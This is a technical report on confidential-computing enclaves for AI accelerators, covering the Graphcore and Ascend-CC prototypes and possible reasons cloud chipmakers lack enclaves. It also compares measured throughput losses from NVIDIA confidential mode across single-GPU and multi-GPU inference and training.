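Graphcore built an enclave into a specialised AI chip, the GC200, before NVIDIA's enclave reached the market. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, which Graphcore developed with Microsoft Research. The GC200 has about 900 megabytes of memory next to its 1,472 cores, so data moves between them without leaving the chip.

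To start an enclave, a separate security chip on the board switches the GC200 into a trusted mode, wipes its memory and signs a report of its settings. From then on, the host cannot access the GC200's memory or change its settings. Only a reset ends the trusted mode, and the reset first erases the memory and keys. The owners of the model and the data check the report and send their keys to the security chip, which loads them into the AES engines. The host does not need its own enclave, because it only handles encrypted code and data.

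These additions took up less than 1% of the chip and required no changes to its cores or memory. With protection on, training a large image-recognition network took 3% longer (1,123 seconds instead of 1,089). The slowdown was 58% for a small network, almost all of it because the prototype firmware was slow to set up the AES engines. Vaswani and colleagues tested a single chip on a development board and left attempts to break the enclave for later work.

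Researchers from Huawei and ETH Zurich added an enclave to an existing AI chip, the Ascend 910A, by changing only its software. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes the five steps of the process.

1. The host copies the encrypted model and prompt into the chip's memory and tells the chip to run the model.
2. The chip's firmware removes the host's access to that memory.
3. The firmware checks the list of operations against a signed version. Otherwise the host could insert a command that copies the prompt elsewhere.
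4. The chip's general-purpose cores decrypt the model and prompt in place, and the chip runs the model.
5. The chip encrypts the answer with the user's key and lets the host collect it.

For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this generally added less than 0.1% to the time for an answer. For a model with only 125 million parameters, it added 16% with a 50-token prompt but 0.91% with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. The general-purpose cores decrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, so decrypting the 140 gigabytes of weights in the example would take at least 23 seconds, which is acceptable because it happens only once, when the model loads. However, the 910A has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least five chips, and Dhar and colleagues tested their system on one.

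Neither prototype appears to have led to a product. But Ascend-CC needed only a root of trust, secure boot, a way to block the host's access to memory, and a few cores that can run AES. Google's Ironwood already has the first two. A lack of expertise is an unlikely reason, since Microsoft helped design Graphcore's enclave years before it launched Maia 200, for which it claims no such protection.

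### Thousands of chips and their links

Specialised chips often work in very large groups. Google Cloud lists 9,216 chips in an Ironwood pod and 9,600 in a TPU 8t pod. The TPU 8t chips form a 3D torus, a grid whose opposite sides are joined, so each chip has six neighbours and a full pod has about 28,800 links. Each link needs encryption hardware and keys at both ends, and the customer has to attest every chip because a compromised one could read whatever its neighbours send it.

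Even the makers that built enclaves postponed encrypting the links between chips. Graphcore's prototype did not encrypt them, and NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance.

The links may explain why Google did not protect whole pods for training, but not why there was no enclave for inference, which needs far fewer chips. The 70-billion-parameter model fits on a single TPU 8t, so it would not use any links. NVIDIA has also encrypted the links between Blackwell GPUs, and says its Rubin system protects 72 GPUs together, though that is still far fewer than the 9,600 chips in a pod. Google Cloud recommends the TPU 8tx for confidential inference and "small-scale training", which may mean that protecting a whole pod remains too hard.

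### Standards, certificates and tools

TDISP, the standard for admitting devices to a confidential virtual machine, arrived late, and AMD published its design for supporting it only in March 2023. NVIDIA used bounce buffers instead of waiting for it, and Graphcore's prototype did not need an enclave on the processor. The delay matters even less to Google and AWS, because they can design their own host hardware and software to suit their chips.

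Attestation is a more serious burden, because the maker has to support it for as long as customers use the chips. Under Graphcore's plan, for example, each board creates its own secret when it first starts, so that not even Graphcore knows it. The company has to collect a certificate request from every board during manufacturing and sign it. As with AMD's processors, a firmware update changes the board's attestation keys, and the original certificate no longer covers them. Graphcore would have to issue another certificate linking the old firmware to the new, and customers' verifiers would have to check both certificates. The company would also have to guard its root key and publish which firmware is current.

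This could be too much for a small chip company with few customers. The large cloud companies already have much of what they need. Google uses its Titan chips for attestation and, according to InfoQ (2025), has extended its Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware. AWS attests the software on its Trainium instances. Neither company offers outsiders a way to check the accelerator itself, and both have little reason to build one unless customers ask.

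Operators also lose tools when they switch on an enclave. Ascend-CC blocks every command for inspecting memory or measuring performance, and NVIDIA disables its performance counters. This matters to an operator with thousands of chips, because one slow or faulty chip can hold up a whole training run, and engineers often need to look inside it to find the fault. But the loss of tools is a poor reason not to build an enclave, because the enclave can be optional, as NVIDIA's is. An operator can then leave it off for its own work and switch it on only for customers who want it.

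### Which explanations survive

NVIDIA built its enclave into its mainstream data-centre GPUs, which most customers use with confidential mode off. The need to encrypt memory cannot explain why other makers have no enclave, since NVIDIA's leaves HBM unencrypted. NVIDIA also managed without TDISP and accepted the loss of tools. It could offer an enclave on a single GPU one generation before it could protect the links between GPUs.

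Weak demand and the burden of attestation remain plausible explanations, because NVIDIA's situation was different in both respects. It sells to many cloud companies whose customers may want protection from those companies, and its large sales help pay for an attestation service. Weak demand is the better explanation for Google, AWS and Microsoft, because they can easily afford such a service.

The TPU 8tx supports this conclusion. *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* (Williams, 2026) reports that it uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, and that Google says the protection barely slows the chip. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google switched to AMD host processors because its audited software for confidential computing runs only on x86, the processor family made by Intel and AMD.

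Google announced a confidential system seven months after the 8t without designing a new accelerator chip. Either the 8t already had the necessary circuits, or Google protects the chip with mechanisms outside it. In either case, the accelerator's design was not the main obstacle. Google offered the protection once it saw regulated companies and governments as a market for it.

### What changes when AI companies use several suppliers

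Demand for enclaves on specialised chips should grow as AI companies run their models on more kinds of chips. When Anthropic runs a model on Google's TPUs or AWS's Trainium, another company operates the hardware, just as when it rents an NVIDIA GPU. A customer as large as Anthropic can make an enclave a condition of a large order.

American export policy may also create demand for enclaves. The US government wants to export complete AI systems, including chips and models, to partner countries. As elsiejang1 points out, local employees, data-centre operators or governments could then threaten the weights. Even a company that runs its own models on its own chips would have reason to want an enclave if other people controlled the building.

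For now, using several suppliers makes weights harder to protect. If the company with the 70-billion-parameter model uses Blackwell GPUs and sends overflow work to Trainium, an attacker can ignore the Blackwell enclave and look for a flaw in AWS's hypervisor. The company's key service also needs separate certificates, reference values and rules for each kind of chip, and a mistake in any of them could release the key.

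For accelerators without an enclave, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which an enclave on the processor controls access to the accelerator, but they acknowledge that this is not completely secure. A company could instead run its most sensitive models only on chips that have enclaves. elsiejang1 expects this rule to become harder to follow as companies use more kinds of hardware. The rule also prevents these models from using the extra capacity a company gets from a second supplier whose chips lack enclaves.

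## The slowdown on a single GPU

Confidential mode hardly slows a GPU's arithmetic, because the GPU still computes with unencrypted data in its own memory. The slowdown comes from traffic between the GPU and the processor, because that traffic has to pass through the encrypted bounce buffers. A model's loss of throughput therefore depends mainly on how often its software makes the two chips communicate. For models that fit on one GPU, researchers have measured losses from under 1% to almost 50%.

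### What costs time and what does not

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured arithmetic speed on a B300, a later Blackwell GPU than the B200. Large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that the GPU ran without contacting the processor took 7,038 milliseconds instead of 7,029. On an H100, Yang and colleagues found that kernels took 0.48% longer on average. The B300's memory speed fell by 9% in one test, but most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence for large effects than for small ones.

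Sending commands to the GPU takes much longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds (millionths of a second) to send one command to a B200 normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds. Waiting for the GPU to finish its work took no longer than normal. The added delay per command is very small, but a server program may send hundreds of commands for every token.

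Copying data takes a fixed amount of time plus some time per byte. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, a protected copy takes about 31 microseconds for 4 kilobytes and about 35 for 64 kilobytes, so size hardly affects the time for small copies. Above roughly a megabyte, the time depends mostly on the encryption, which takes about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte, or about 10 gigabytes per second. An ordinary copy runs at more than 50 gigabytes per second.

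During decode, only a few kilobytes per token cross between the chips, so the per-byte overhead is negligible and most of the slowdown comes from fixed overhead. The per-byte overhead matters when a server loads a model or moves large amounts of data in and out of the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* identifies the same two sources of delay, submitting work and the speed of copying.

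### A worked example on a B200

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing services, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small. But their method makes the comparison fairly reliable. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, with the same disks and GPU, and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and whether Intel TDX protected the virtual machine. Their figures therefore include the slowdown from both. They also restarted the machine before each run, because leftovers from earlier programs could slow the GPU down. Without a restart, one workload had appeared to lose 16% of its performance when it had lost only 2%.

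One test used vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, to run Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The GPU processed eight requests at a time and produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection. Each decode step generates one token for every request, so a step took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds. With protection, the GPU produced 1,179 tokens per second and a step took 6.79 milliseconds, which is 2.28 milliseconds longer.

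Asad and Grunseid attribute this to the commands. According to them, vLLM sends about 185 commands per step, which gives

185 commands × 12 microseconds = 2.22 milliseconds

and this is close to the measured delay. Encryption itself used only 0.5% of the processor's time.

The added 2.28 milliseconds make the step 50% longer, but throughput falls by 33%, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. If protection increases the time by a fraction x, throughput falls by x ÷ (1 + x). Some studies report added time and others report lost throughput, so the same slowdown can look much larger in one study than in another.

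The close match between prediction and measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Asad and Grunseid calculated the number 185 by dividing the measured delay by 12 microseconds. They write that it equals the number of pieces into which vLLM splits each step, but they do not show a separate count. They also wrote a simple test program that imitates decode and sends 181 commands per step. The formula predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds for this program, but the measured delay was 3.7 milliseconds.

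Yin and Wang of Phala, which also sells such services, explain vLLM's loss differently. When they served a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300 with 128 simultaneous requests, vLLM lost 26% of its throughput. Almost all of the delay they recorded was in 1,138 small copies to the GPU, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. Combining some of these copies or reusing their memory barely helped, but changing when vLLM reads results back from the GPU did. The small copies were therefore probably slow partly because they had to wait for other traffic.

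Both explanations may be partly right, since the teams used different models and numbers of requests. Under both, the loss comes from many small exchanges between the chips, so a faster cipher would hardly reduce it.

### Why unpatched software lost more than a third

Asad and Grunseid found the largest losses in a normally configured server when they used SGLang, another popular program for serving models. They ran Qwen3-8B on one B200 with the released version of SGLang. Throughput fell 34% with 16 simultaneous requests, from 3,828 to 2,513 tokens per second, and 39% with 64 requests, from 11,137 to 6,805.

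The cause was the way SGLang reads each new token back from the GPU. Normally, this copy is asynchronous, meaning that the program requests it and continues without waiting for it to finish. The program prepares the next step while the GPU is still working, so the GPU can start that step without a pause.

In confidential mode, the token has to come back through the bounce buffer, and the request for the copy does not return until the copy is complete. The program cannot prepare the next step while it waits, so the GPU finishes its work and sits idle. This happens at every step, even though the token is tiny. Verma and Drean (2026) describe the same problem in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

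Asad and Grunseid's other measurements fit this explanation. With 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and its power consumption fell from 687 to 543 watts because it spent more time waiting.

Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, lost only 1.7% to 2.8% on the same hardware. Each of its steps depends on an update from the previous one, so SGLang cannot overlap the steps by preparing them in advance, even when protection is off. Confidential mode therefore could not slow this model by removing that overlap.

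### How software removes most of the loss

Confidential mode adds a fixed delay to each command, so the total delay is much smaller if the software sends fewer commands. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of commands that the GPU can replay when it receives a single command. In Asad and Grunseid's test program, confidential mode made a decode step take 2.4 times as long without a graph, but only 4% longer when one graph contained the whole step.

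In practice, server programs often record only parts of a step. vLLM interrupts its recording at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to the earlier ones, so it still has to send many commands. Even partial recording reduces the slowdown. Without recorded graphs, vLLM lost 48% of its throughput in Asad and Grunseid's tests, compared with 33% in the example above.

Programmers can fix the blocked copy by moving the copy to a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. That thread waits for the token while the main thread prepares the next step. This change reduced SGLang's time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

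A third change makes the software read the GPU's global clock instead of relying on event timing, which is unreliable and can lead software to pick slow kernels.

With these changes, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen2.5-72B with compressed weights on one B200. Between 1 and 32 simultaneous requests, throughput changed by between a 0.2% gain and a 0.6% loss, which is within the noise. This is encouraging for the company with the 70-billion-parameter model, which is almost the same size. In ten further tests with different prompt and answer lengths, the median loss was 1.2%. The worst was 6.5%, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024, so the paper's headline figure of under 1% does not hold for every load.

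The earlier 39% is also not entirely comparable, because it came from a model with 8 billion parameters. A larger model takes longer per step, so a fixed delay matters less. But the recovery in SGLang's time per token suggests that the patches account for most of the improvement.

Yin and Wang achieved a smaller improvement in vLLM by changing one setting. They switched off the overlap between steps, which reduced the loss on a B300 from 21% to 9%. This helped because overlap no longer had any benefit in confidential mode, but vLLM still spent time managing it. Almost all of the remaining 9% came from running without overlap, since an unprotected GPU with the same setting was only about 1% faster than the protected one.

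They also moved the blocked copy to a separate thread, as in SGLang. With 512 simultaneous requests, this reduced the loss from 17% to 8%, closing about half of the gap. In their summary, they describe the change as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but in the throughputs they list, 92% is the protected GPU's speed relative to the unprotected one's. They had to return the B300 before they could repeat this test, but a similar patch on an H200 increased protected throughput by 6% to 7%.

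Tinfoil, the company where Verma and Drean work, also found that the slowdown depends strongly on the software. Programs adapted to confidential mode took as little as 1% more time per token. Unadapted vLLM took from 30% to over 100% more, a throughput loss of 23% to over 50%. These ranges include results from machines with eight GPUs.

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the separate thread was not yet standard in released server programs. Customers can therefore switch on confidential mode without changing their code, as NVIDIA promises, but their programs may run more slowly than they would with the separate thread. A customer should check that their version of the server program includes the patches before estimating how many GPUs they need.

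### Why other studies report different losses

Several studies have measured the slowdown on single Hopper GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) used a rented Azure machine with an H100 and an AMD processor. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used Google's confidential machine with one H100. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested an H200, which has the same design as the H100 but more memory. The table compares their results with those from Blackwell GPUs, showing the percentage of unprotected throughput lost.

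| Study | GPU and processor protection | Model and server program | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, AMD | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | Various batch and prompt sizes | 7.5% down to 4.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | H100, Intel TDX | Llama 3 8B, vLLM | Batches of 1 to 128 | 0 to 13% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
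| Wang and colleagues | H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Intel TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | Batches of 1 to 64 | About 39% down to 26% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Intel TDX | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM | 128 simultaneous requests | 21%, or 9% with overlap off |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, unpatched SGLang | 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34% to 39% |
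| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Intel TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% |

The published figures disagree partly because they define the loss differently. Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the drop in throughput by the protected throughput. Dividing by the unprotected throughput gives the 15.0% and 17.5% in the table.

Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 62.8% for a batch of one and 35.0% for a batch of 64. They probably calculated it in the same way. A 62.8% fall in throughput would have almost tripled the time between tokens, but they found that it rose by 73.9%.

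Larger batches and longer prompts usually reduce the slowdown, because the GPU does more work per exchange with the CPU. When Schambach and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 32 to 1,024 tokens, the added delay before the first token fell from 38.3% to 11.2%. Yang and colleagues found the same effect when training six image-recognition models on an H100. The average throughput loss fell from 24% with batches of 64 images to 7.3% with batches of 1,024.

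Faster GPUs tend to lose more performance. Yin and Wang found that a vLLM workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 shortened the computing time but not the exchanges with the processor. Short computing time may also explain the large loss on the H200, where Schambach and colleagues ran a small model with one-byte weights on NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, a server program optimised for speed. They used a version from January 2025, whereas Verma and Drean got their good results with a much newer version that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode.

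Chrapek and colleagues found low losses, which are plausible for a slower GPU, but they compared two types of rented machine and could not switch protection on and off on the same machine. Wang and colleagues did not measure what caused the losses they found.

Wang and colleagues show that an average loss can understate the effect on users. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the protected H100 reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while the unprotected one reached 1.01 with 40. With 32 requests in progress, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without, because only the protected machine had reached its limit. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point for similar machines.

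A light load can hide the slowdown in the same way. When Yin and Wang sent a B300 only 1.19 requests per second, trusted execution reduced its throughput by just 1.1%. The GPU had spare capacity, so we can infer little from this result about how many more requests it could have handled.

### Loading models through the encrypted link

A server has to copy all of a model's weights to the GPU before it can answer the first request, so the time per byte matters here. Asad and Grunseid put the speed of protected copying at about 10 gigabytes per second in most of their paper, but a passage on tests with several GPUs gives 3.5, compared with 51.6 without protection. They do not explain the difference between the two protected speeds. Copying the company's 140 gigabytes of weights would take 14 seconds at the higher protected speed and 40 at the lower, compared with 2.7 without protection.

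The way the test program copies the data may account for the difference. Yin and Wang measured about 5 gigabytes per second with one program and 11 with another on the same type of GPU. The kind of memory can matter too. Programmers normally use pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can read it directly. Pinned memory is usually faster, but on a B300 in confidential mode, Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 gigabytes per second from pinned memory and 15 from ordinary memory. Yang and colleagues found no such difference on an H100.

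The processor also limits the speed. Yang and colleagues reached only 3.03 gigabytes per second with an older Intel processor, on which one core could encrypt 3.36 gigabytes per second. A core in Asad and Grunseid's machine could encrypt 13.9 gigabytes per second. This explains why results differ between machines, but not why Asad and Grunseid report two speeds for the same machine.

Using more threads does not speed up copying data to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that 16 threads were about half as fast as one. Yin and Wang got around this by opening several CUDA contexts, which are separate working sessions on the GPU. With 24 contexts, the total speed on an RTX PRO 6000 rose from about 5 to 35 gigabytes per second.

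They used this to load GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 gigabytes, onto a B300. vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds, while their own loader took 8.4 seconds with eight contexts prepared in advance. They call this a 34-fold slowdown from confidential mode, but they measured both times with protection on and give no time for an unprotected GPU. At 11 gigabytes per second, the copying alone would take about 6 seconds, so most of the 287 seconds must have come from the way the standard loader worked.

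Attestation adds little to start-up time. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds to attest an Intel virtual machine and an H200 together, with the verifier on the same machine.

### Swapping models and running out of memory

Loading time matters little if a server keeps the same model for days, but a lot if it changes models every few minutes. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one H100. The GPU held one model at a time, so the server had to load a model whenever it switched to requests for a different one. Each test lasted 20 minutes and used one of several patterns of incoming requests.

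Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, which means that the mode reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. The whole difference came from loading models, which took much longer in confidential mode. Once a model was loaded, the GPU processed requests equally fast in both modes. Even without confidential mode, the GPU spent less than half of its time on inference. With a 40-second deadline, the server completed about 50% of requests in time in confidential mode and 70% without it.

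These results are for a server that swaps models constantly, which an operator can often avoid. The three models' weights total 60 gigabytes, so all of them would have fitted in the H100's 80 gigabytes, though with limited space for users' data. An operator can also collect more requests for one model before switching to the next.

The slowdown is greatest when a model does not fit in GPU memory. The server then keeps part of the model in CPU memory and repeatedly copies it to the GPU, a technique called offloading. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports that confidential mode reduced the throughput of FlexGen, a program designed for offloading, by up to 88.2%.

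Suppose 20 gigabytes of the company's model did not fit in GPU memory and had to cross the link in every decode step. Each transfer would take 0.4 seconds at 51.6 gigabytes per second, or 2 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. A GPU with more memory, or a compressed version of the model, would be a much better solution than faster encryption.

Servers also offload each user's intermediate results to avoid reprocessing long conversations. When Yin and Wang's server had to copy these results back to a B300, the delay before the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Switching off vLLM's overlap reduced the delay to 413 milliseconds, because the large copies no longer competed with the small ones for the link. On an RTX PRO 6000, Yin and Wang also had the server save only data it had seen at least twice. This cut the saved data from 2.3 gigabytes to 2.3 megabytes and the delay from 1,615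 to 544 milliseconds.

Unified memory lets a GPU program use data in the CPU's memory as if it were in the GPU's, and the system moves pages across when the program needs them. In confidential mode, the system has to encrypt every page it moves. Yang and colleagues found that kernels using unified memory ran 189 times slower on average in this mode.

### Predicting the loss for a given workload

These measurements lead to a simple rule for estimating the loss on a single GPU:

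added time per step = commands per step × 12 microseconds + extra copying time + time the GPU waits for blocked copies

throughput lost = added time ÷ (unprotected step time + added time)

Suppose a decode step of the company's model takes 20 milliseconds on one B200 without protection. With protection on, if the server program sends 185 commands per step, they add 2.2 milliseconds and throughput falls by 10%. If blocked copies also leave the GPU idle for 3 milliseconds per step, the loss rises to 21%. With patched software that avoids the idle time and sends only 10 commands per step, the loss is 0.6%.

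The rule can overestimate the loss because it adds up all the delays. Yang and colleagues use a more detailed model that leaves out any delay that overlaps with useful work. If the processor sends its commands while the GPU is still busy with earlier ones, the extra 12 microseconds per command may add nothing to the total running time.

The rule can also underestimate the loss, as it did for Asad and Grunseid's test program. The 12-microsecond figure comes from one type of machine. Verma and Drean measured about 19 extra microseconds per command on a B300 system, and Asad and Grunseid found a higher overhead when a virtual machine had eight GPUs. Encrypted NVLink adds further overhead that the rule does not include.

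The idle time is the hardest part to predict, because it depends on how the server program schedules work and can change when that program is updated. The rule is therefore most useful for finding which part of a workload is likely to be slow. To decide how many GPUs to rent, a customer should run their own model with realistic prompts on the same machine, once with protection and once without.

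## The slowdown when many GPUs work together

When a model runs on several GPUs, the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results. On Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, the NVLink connections encrypt this traffic, which causes a slowdown in addition to the delays between processor and GPU. A well-configured server with eight B200s lost about 3% of its throughput under a typical load, and training on the same machine lost 10% to 19%. Nobody appears to have published measurements of confidential GPUs working together across several machines, where the obstacles are greatest.

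### How much each way of splitting a model sends

Tensor parallelism divides every layer of the model among the GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result with its share of the weights. An operation called an all-reduce then adds up the partial results and gives every GPU the complete sum. The GPUs usually have to wait for this sum before they can continue.

Suppose the company's 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers with two all-reduces each, and represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers. If two GPUs share the model, each sends 2.6 megabytes per token, or 10.7 gigabytes for a 4,096-token prompt.

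Pipeline parallelism puts the first 40 layers on one GPU and the other 40 on the second. The intermediate result crosses the link only once, so processing the same prompt transfers 67 megabytes.

With data parallelism, each GPU has a complete copy of the model and handles its own requests. The copies exchange nothing during inference, but in training they have to combine their gradients, the corrections each copy calculates for the weights.

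Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Each layer contains many of these small networks, and each token uses only a few. The GPUs send each token's data to the right experts and collect the results. This all-to-all exchange often consists of many small messages.

### What encryption does to the links

Asad and Grunseid measured these exchanges on four B200s. Encryption slowed all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second (16%) and all-to-all from 149 to 130 (13%). They give both losses as 10%, which does not match their own figures. A small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7, a delay that hurts expert parallelism most. NVIDIA's forum answer that the links encrypt at close to full speed is therefore roughly right for large transfers but not for small ones.

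Larger batches do not remove this cost. The extra time per command on a single GPU is fixed, so a larger batch spreads it over more tokens. But doubling the batch also doubles the data that the GPUs exchange, along with most of the arithmetic, so exchanges still take up a similar share of the time. At the measured speeds, an all-reduce takes 19% longer with encryption, which gives a simple estimate:

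added time = share of time spent waiting for exchanges × 19%

If the GPUs wait for exchanges 20% of the time, each step takes about 4% longer. Exchanges that run while the GPUs do other work add no time.

On eight B200s, the loss grew with the number of simultaneous requests, from around zero at one to eight requests to 5.4% at 64. It was also 5.4% at 128.

Even encrypted NVLink is far faster than the alternatives. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300s in one confidential virtual machine, but they had no unencrypted measurement for comparison. With NVLink switched off, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network protocol that ran at about 10 megabytes per second. The 10.7 gigabytes in the example would take 21 milliseconds over NVLink and 18 minutes over this fallback, so a customer should check that NVLink is active.

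Yin and Wang also found that a B300 server's owner can divide it into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs for different customers. The company could therefore rent just two GPUs, whereas Hopper's multi-GPU mode would require it to rent all eight. However, the host's software still programs the switches between the GPUs, and customers cannot verify that software or its routing tables through attestation.

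### Inference on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid's main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. They ran it on their patched version of SGLang, with tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs. In the reference load, the server handled 32 requests at a time, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. They ran this load five times in each mode and repeated the comparison in a second session. The median loss was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in the other.

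On four GPUs the loss was only 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each all-reduce. The four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as the eight, so using more GPUs than this model needs wastes far more capacity than encryption does.

The slowdown depended heavily on the length of the answers. The table shows the results for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests. The last column gives the extra time per request, calculated from the throughput.

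| Answer length | Tokens per second without protection | With protection | Throughput lost | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.8 seconds |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.8 seconds |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 1.0 seconds |
| 2,048 tokens, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.3 seconds |
| 2,048 tokens, first repeated session | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.9 seconds |

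The 1.1% is probably too low. It comes from a single run of the reference load, and another run of the same load lost 4.8%. The repeated runs suggest the loss falls from about 14% for short answers to about 3% for long ones.

The added time is nearly constant, at 0.7 to 1 second in all but the noisy single run. Most of the delay therefore occurs once per request, and generating more tokens adds little. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to prefill, when the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt and have to wait for them. During decode, the GPUs exchange results for only one token per request, and they do so while waiting for their memory anyway.

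Slower all-reduces probably don't explain the whole slowdown. With 256-token answers, requests took 17% longer. If slower all-reduces were the only cause, the GPUs would have to spend about 90% of their time on exchanges. The added time was about the same for prompts of 512 tokens (0.6 seconds) as for prompts of 4,096 (0.55 seconds), although the longer prompts require eight times as much traffic. Commands may contribute to the slowdown, since Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per command in a virtual machine with eight GPUs. The loss of NVSwitch multicast may also contribute.

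### Long prompts and the choice of split

In another pair of tests, Asad and Grunseid increased the prompt length from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with 256-token answers and 32 simultaneous requests. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs and used tensor parallelism across two GPUs for attention. Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, ran on eight GPUs. Each of the eight computed attention for its own requests, so the GPUs had to exchange data only for the experts.

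| Prompt length | MiniMax, attention split: throughput lost | Added time per request | Qwen, attention not split: throughput lost | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 0.7 seconds | 11.1% | 1.2 seconds |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 1.3 seconds | 8.3% | 1.1 seconds |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 1.5 seconds | 2.2% | 0.5 seconds |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 3.1 seconds | 1.8% | 0.8 seconds |

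With MiniMax, the added time quadrupled as the prompts grew, as one would expect if encrypted all-reduces cause much of it. With Qwen, the added time did not grow, so it became a smaller share of each request's total time. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend data and expert parallelism over tensor parallelism for long prompts. They also expect almost no added time with pipeline parallelism, but did not test it.

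The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited because the two tests differ in the model, the number of GPUs and the number format as well as in the split. It also does not fit one further result, in which MiniMax ran with tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs and showed no measurable loss with prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 2,048. That was a single run with a different software configuration and only 16 simultaneous requests, so an operator with long prompts should test both kinds of split.

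### NVIDIA's benchmark on the B300

NVIDIA published its own benchmark in 2026, using Qwen3.5-397B on B300s with one-byte weights and patched software. It tested 4 to 256 simultaneous requests with 1,024-token answers. Throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts. These results agree well with Asad and Grunseid's, which also show a smaller loss for longer prompts.

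NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance, but only two of its fourteen tests reached that level. The average loss was 3.9%. NVIDIA also says it measured the wait for the first token, where a delay that occurs once per request would be most noticeable, but it does not publish the results.

The benchmark does not show how much of the loss comes from NVLink, because NVIDIA does not specify how many GPUs it used or how it split the model between them. The model's weights take up 397 gigabytes and a B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so NVIDIA must have used at least two GPUs. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected baseline without symmetric memory, an option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs. If that option helps this model, the loss compared with the fastest unprotected server would be larger than the benchmark shows.

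### Training on eight GPUs

Training resembles prefill more than decode, because the GPUs process many tokens at once and exchange large amounts of data at every step. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their own models on eight B200s, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model.

| Model and number format | Step time without protection | With protection | Added time | Throughput lost |
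|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, two-byte numbers | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% | 12% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% | 10% |
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, FP8 | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% | 19% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted exchanges, because the arithmetic and memory ran at normal speed. Better server software cannot remove this slowdown, though splitting the model differently might reduce it.

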